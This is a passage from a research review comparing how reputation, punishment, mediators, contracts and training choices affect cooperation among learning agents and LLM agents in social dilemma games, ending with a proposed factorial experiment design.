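Reputation worked much less well in the broadest comparison so far, *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four social dilemmas. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and were prompted to maximize their own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

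| Mechanism | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, including the conduct of earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

A mediator acts for the players who delegate their decision to it, and the action it takes depends on how many players delegate. A contract sets payments between players for particular actions. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. Both mechanisms can make defection unprofitable immediately, whereas a good reputation benefits an agent only if later partners respond to it.

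In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, models often did not reward cooperation. They defected against 80–100% of partners that had defected in the previous round, but they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so an agent had little reason to build a good record.

Several differences could explain why gossip worked better in ALIGN. Its agents read explicit praise and criticism, while those in *CoopEval* had to interpret a plain list of actions. The *CoopEval* populations also mixed different models, and in its prisoner's dilemma the benefit of cooperation to the other player (b) was only twice the cost to the cooperator (c). Agents still had enough reason to value future rounds, since the game continued after each round with probability 0.8, well above c/b = 0.5.

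Some of the results are hard to explain by incentives. Cooperation under reputation tended to be higher when another round was less likely, contrary to theory and to the pattern in ALIGN. More information about earlier partners did not increase cooperation, whereas it seemed to in the 2024 experiment. However, the difference between the two reputation scores in the table is well within their margins of error.

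Cooperation rates without reputation cues also vary between experiments. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time without such cues, compared with 20% for models tuned only to follow instructions. Recording actions publicly raised these rates by 12 and 4 percentage points, respectively. In Zhu and colleagues' game, reasoning models never cooperated without gossip, so a baseline from one experiment cannot serve as the control for another.

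Sanctions have had mixed results. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that punishment slightly reduced agents' contributions to a public good but substantially raised humans' contributions in the experiments used for comparison. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, like the cooperators early in Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiment. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

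Groups of current agents can also perform badly without exploiting one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) had agents for 4 to 16 researchers share a limited computing budget. Separate Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent serving everyone achieved 64%. In larger teams, many agents never acted, a problem that a record of past defections might not solve.

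### Was the cooperation there from the start?

*The Memory Curse* (2026) reports results for four models playing a prisoner's dilemma with reasoning turned off. With no history to read, they cooperated between 87% and 100% of the time.

The effect of seeing more past rounds depended on the model. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could read one past round but only 25% when it could read 80. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated almost every time, however much history they had. If models like these two cooperated in a reputation experiment, that would be little evidence that reputation was the cause.

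Part of this tendency may come from the models' training text. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines Llama 3 8B by estimating which answer the model favours at each layer. The version without instruction tuning leaned toward cooperation more strongly than the tuned one, which shifted back toward defection in its final layer. In this small model, at least, instruction tuning weakened an existing tendency to cooperate.

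Models may also recognize a famous game. Tewolde and colleagues found the most cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and suspect that one reason may be that it appears often in training data. But familiarity does not guarantee cooperation, because nearly all their models defected when they played the game only once.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that game experiments show models can sustain norms, but that even well-controlled ones do not reveal what models treat as important when no experimenter has set the payoffs.

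### Training language models on their own rewards

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several open models by reinforcement learning in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games. They removed the prisoner's dilemma's name and called its actions A and B to make the game harder to recognize. Their models are the closest match to the self-learning agents in the other experiments.

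All the models showed some cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma before training, earning more than they would from mutual defection, but their rewards gradually fell to that level during ordinary reinforcement learning. This training also led to greedy play in both bargaining games.

Piche and colleagues prevented the decline with a method called Advantage Alignment. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than expected. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. The new method instead uses this total:

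own advantage + βγ × partner's advantage × discounted sum of own past advantages

Here β sets the strength of the added term. Suppose βγ is 0.5, and helping has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 5 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to 1, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.5, so training makes helping more likely. If they add up to −1, the total is −3.5, so training makes helping less likely. The agent thus learns to treat its partner well or badly depending on how well things have gone for the agent itself.

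In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way averaged 2.96 points per round, compared with 1 point without the added term. They learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. A new model trained against them also learned to cooperate. Training was sometimes unstable, and two of eight runs converged to greedy play.

The agents learned this cooperation with considerable help from the designers, who built reciprocity into the training rule. The rule also requires access to the partner's advantages. The agents faced the same partner repeatedly, so the experiment tests direct reciprocity rather than reputation among strangers.

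A similar experiment could separate learned from pre-existing cooperation. Researchers could first train a model on its own rewards until it defects, then continue training two copies of the population in games with strangers. One copy would see accurate reputations and the other shuffled ones. If cooperation returned only with accurate reputations, the agents would have learned it from their rewards, although their understanding of reputation would still come from earlier training. If cooperation did not return, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model trained to defect may cooperate too rarely to discover that a good reputation increases its rewards.

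## Timing and methods compared

The experiments measure training in episodes, steps, rounds or batches, which makes their timings hard to compare. The number of games each agent has played is a more useful common unit, but none of the studies reports it, so the figures below are estimates from the published group sizes and episode lengths.

### Games per agent

In the 2021 experiment with labels, Anastassacos and colleagues ran 200 encounters per episode among ten agents. Each encounter had two players, so each agent played about 40 games per episode (200 × 2 ÷ 10). In the punishment experiment by Dasgupta and Musolesi, each agent played ten rounds with its own partner and, on average, ten more with agents that had chosen or drawn it as their partner. On the grid that Zhao and colleagues used, each agent played four games per step.

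| Experiment | Point in training | Games per agent | Cooperation at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels under stern judging | End (episode 10,000) | 400,000 | Still unreliable |
| Direct punishment, larger refund | Episode 350 | 7,000 | Rising rapidly |
| Grid, low temptation | Step 10,000 | 40,000 | Starting to rise |
| Grid, near the threshold | Step 100,000 | 400,000 | Starting to recover |
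| Grid, longest published run | Step 150 million | 600 million | High |

The figure for the label experiment may be too low, because the paper also describes rounds in which every agent gets a partner. With 200 such rounds per episode, each agent would play 2 million games in total.

On the lower estimate, the label experiment ended at about the point where cooperation on the grid begins to recover, so it was not long enough to rule out later cooperation. However, with an exploration rate of 0.1, a label learner that preferred to defect would still have cooperated at random about 20,000 times in 400,000 games. On the grid, where the exploration rate was 0.01, a defecting agent did so only about 450 times between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The label learners had enough opportunities to cooperate, but cooperating did not earn them more than defecting.

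### Why the same number of games can teach different amounts

The number of games an agent plays can differ from the number of times it corrects its estimates. On the grid, an agent averages four games into each correction. The batches are larger in Barfuss and Meylahn's repeated prisoner's dilemma, where agents with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds needed 20 to 33 corrections to reach high cooperation, while agents that updated after every round needed about a million.

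Agents also differ in how long they keep old experience. Anastassacos and colleagues replaced each agent's stored games every episode. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's study, the network that plays the dilemma can store 131,072 experiences, while an average agent plays only about 40,000 games in a run. Unless the program clears this memory, the network can keep learning from the earliest games, when moves were mostly random and agents often punished cooperators. It can also use the same game in many updates.

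Agents need more experience to fill a larger table. The label learners had four estimates to learn, compared with twelve on the grid. In grid runs that ended in defection, Zhao and colleagues found that the estimates for neighbourhoods with three or more cooperators stayed close to their random starting values, because agents rarely saw such neighbourhoods. Ku and colleagues found a related effect. A higher learning rate reduced the highest level of cooperation when agents had few neighbours, but increased cooperation when they had many and saw each possible situation less often.

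Some agents learn from other agents' games. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 900 agents on a grid, all using the same deep Q-network. Each agent played about 380,000 games, but the network could learn from the moves of all 900, about 86 million in total.

In the river-cleaning game, the agents trained for 100,000 episodes, while the people played 14 after their tutorials.

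### Four kinds of learning curve

Cooperation follows a few recurring patterns over training, and similar curves can have different causes.

| Curve | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rise | Grid with low temptation | Rewards favour cooperation from the start |
| Long defection, then a jump | Direct punishment | Agents must first learn something else, such as whom to punish |
| Collapse, then recovery | Grid near the threshold | Isolated cooperators lose out, but surviving clusters grow |
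| Lasting defection | Punishment at a loss | No agent gains by changing its behaviour alone |

A jump can also come from a lucky series of outcomes or from the population reaching a tipping point, as in Chiva Gil's experiment with labels. If luck triggers the jump, it should happen at widely different times in repeated runs. If the agents must first learn a particular skill, the jump should come after they learn it in every run.

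Average curves can hide this difference. When every run jumps at a different time, the average rises smoothly even though no single population changed gradually. The average can also fall at a level where no run settled. If half of Zhao and colleagues' runs at a temptation of 0.47 ended with 80% cooperation and half with none, the average would be 40%.

Smoothing also makes the timing less precise. In the punishment experiment, each 100-episode average covers about 2,000 games per agent, a large share of the 7,000 games played before cooperation rises.

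A curve that shows lasting defection is the hardest to interpret. Cooperation may be unstable, in which case more training will not help, or it may be stable but hard to reach. Researchers can distinguish these cases by starting a second set of agents with estimates that favour the cooperative strategy. Cooperation is unstable under those conditions if these agents also end up defecting, and stable but hard to reach if they continue to cooperate.

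Cooperation may not last after it rises. If Dasgupta and Musolesi had stopped at episode 500, they would have recommended reputations based only on punishment, which did worse later.

### What each method can answer

| Method | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary stability analysis | Can a rare newcomer with another strategy do better? | Whether individuals can learn the strategy |
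| Stability analysis of learning | Will learners that start near a set of policies stay there? | Whether they will get there, and how soon |
| Simulation | What do particular learners do from a particular start? | Whether other settings would give the same result |
| Matched human experiment | Do people respond to the same change as the agents do? | Whether they respond for the same reason |

The outcome of learning also depends on whether agents choose between whole strategies or single actions. Geng and colleagues simulated agents that chose among 100 whole strategies for the repeated donation game, each of which responds only to the partner's last move. The population went from always defecting to tit-for-tat, then to a more forgiving version, and finally cycled among three strategies with cooperation close to 100%. Agents that learned the value of single actions in the same game instead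 settled on win-stay, lose-shift, which was not among the 100 strategies because it also depends on the agent's own last move. Tit-for-tat is never stable for agents that learn single actions, but it helped the agents that chose whole strategies move away from defection.

Simulations can reveal strategies that nobody thought to analyse. Zheng and colleagues describe one such strategy, memory-two bilateral reciprocity, which researchers found with multi-agent reinforcement learning and then checked mathematically.

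Simulation can also help predict which of several stable outcomes a group will reach. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the outcome a population learns most easily can act as a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it. Simulations can test this idea, but the result may depend on the learning algorithm.

People in the human experiment may still have been learning, even though their returns did not change significantly. Each test included only 12 groups, so it could have missed a moderate improvement. The groups' use of separate territories did change significantly between their first and second sets of episodes, which suggests that people were still adjusting.

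Comparisons between theory and simulation also need a common measure. Anastassacos and colleagues measured cooperation while agents were still making random moves. At their exploration rate, an agent departs from its preferred action one time in twenty, and under stern judging it then also loses its good label. Even a population of perfect discriminators would therefore cooperate only about 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the time. Cooperation in the study reached 90% when fixed agents and introspection were combined, which is close to this maximum. With labels alone, cooperation was far lower, so random moves cannot explain that failure.

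### Design choices that can decide the result

| Design choice | How it can change the result |
|---|---|
| Whether agents see their own reputation | Learners that saw only their partner's label mostly defected, while a larger population that saw both labels cooperated |
| Whether punishing pays | All populations cooperated when just punishers gained 2 points, and none did when they lost 3 |
| Fixed cooperative agents | With 20% fixed discriminators, the other agents learned to discriminate too |
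| Built-in motives | An introspective reward can favour cooperation even without labels |
| Exploration rate | Too little can cause false cooperation, and too much can disrupt real cooperation |
| Population size | Cooperation under COOPER fell from 73% with 10 agents to 34% with 60 |
| Measure of success | Combining both forms of punishment gave the fastest and highest cooperation but the lowest reward |

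The effects of population size are easy to confuse with those of experience. In the punishment experiment, each agent plays about 20 games per episode regardless of group size, which makes the similar results for 5 to 30 agents more informative. If researchers kept 200 encounters per episode and doubled the group, each agent would get half as much practice.

The best mechanism can also depend on when training stops. Third-party punishment produced the highest group reward until about episode 412, after which direct punishment did better.

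Individual and group measures can give opposite results. In the human river game, players who cleaned more than their groupmates ate fewer apples than them, but groups that cleaned more ate more apples on average. Cleaning would look harmful if researchers measured only individual success, and they would miss the temptation to free-ride if they measured only group success.

### Sensitivity to the learning algorithm

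Weng and Lee studied exploration most directly. They trained their agents with different amounts of early exploration, then turned learning off and measured cooperation over 5,000 further steps. More exploration during training led to less cooperation, especially when the payoffs strongly favoured defection.

They attribute this to the shared network, which distinguished cooperative from defecting situations less clearly as exploration increased. Cooperation was more robust when the agents were divided at random into ten groups, each with its own network. It was also more robust when the network received information about how far training had progressed and how much agents were exploring. Cooperation survived when agents were connected in a grid, but not when they were connected at random.

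This evidence supports their explanation, but cooperation that disappears with more exploration could also have been false from the start, like the temporary cooperation that Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss found among agents that explored in a similar way. Separate networks also change how much experience each network receives, so the benefit may not come only from reduced sharing.

The learning rate and discount factor can matter as much as the social mechanism. Zheng and colleagues describe different settings that lead two Q-learners to high cooperation, low cooperation or complete defection in the same game. Ku and colleagues found almost no cooperation when the discount factor was 0.7 or lower, regardless of the number of neighbours.

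*Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026), which covers the same model as the work by Li and colleagues, varied the learning rate and the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.9. Low learning rates and high discount factors generally favoured cooperation, and combining reputation-based exploration with uneven reputation changes helped throughout that range. The result is therefore less likely to be due to a coincidental choice of settings.

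The main experiments use very different discount factors. A reward of 1 point in every round is worth 10 points in total to Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, 100 to Anastassacos and colleagues', and 1,000 to Geng and colleagues'. Reputation affects rewards later than a fine does, so comparisons at a low discount factor tend to favour punishment.

Tuning can also make a mechanism look more reliable than it is. Dasgupta and Musolesi tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one with the highest average group reward. They also chose networks with 128 hidden units because smaller ones gave less consistent results. With 64 units, the final level of cooperation under direct punishment varied much more between runs. These are reasonable ways to find a working system, but they do not show how often an untuned one would cooperate.

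A direct replication of the 2021 label experiment would also help, since none of the later experiments with stern judging kept its design.

### A fair test of all four influences

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several factors, could compare the four influences. In it, 50 Q-learners would play the donation game in random pairs, with b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.99. Each influence would be either on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

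| Influence | On | Off |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation as information | Agents see their own and their partner's label under stern judging | Agents see labels shuffled across the population |
| Self-assessment signal | Agents give themselves 0.6 points for cooperating | No bonus |
| Rewards from others | Agents can pay 0.6 points to give their partner 0.6 | The same choice is free and has no effect |
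| Punishment | Agents can pay 0.6 points to take 0.6 from their partner | The same choice is free and has no effect |

Keeping the shuffled labels and the choices that have no effect gives every agent a table of the same size. The bonus, reward and fine are each smaller than the cost of cooperating, but any two together exceed it, so the experiment could show whether they reinforce one another. The strength of reputation can't be fixed in the same way, because a label's value depends entirely on how other agents respond to it.

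Self-interested agents may never spend points to reward or punish others. Researchers should therefore repeat the 12 combinations that include either option, this time refunding 0.7 points to an agent that rewards a cooperator or punishes a defector. Each act would then earn the agent a profit of 0.1 points. These repeats would bring the total to 28 conditions.

Each condition should be tested with agents that initially prefer to defect and with agents that initially prefer to discriminate, each at exploration rates of 0.01 and 0.1. With 30 runs per setting, the total is 3,360 runs. If every agent played a million games, the experiment would involve 84 billion encounters, which is practical for learners with small tables.

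At the end of each run, researchers would turn off learning and exploration and measure cooperation. They would report game payoffs separately from bonuses and refunds. The time of emergence would be the number of games per agent before cooperation rises above 50% and stays there. Runs that never reach this point should remain in the results.

For a given start and exploration rate, the 16 basic combinations provide 240 runs with each influence and 240 without it. The standard error of the difference in the share of runs that reach cooperation would be at most 4.6 percentage points, versus 12.9 if researchers compared only two groups of 30 runs. The results would also test Dasgupta and Musolesi's view that reputation works only in combination with other mechanisms. If they are right, accurate labels should make no difference when the other three influences are off, but should increase cooperation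 when at least one is on.
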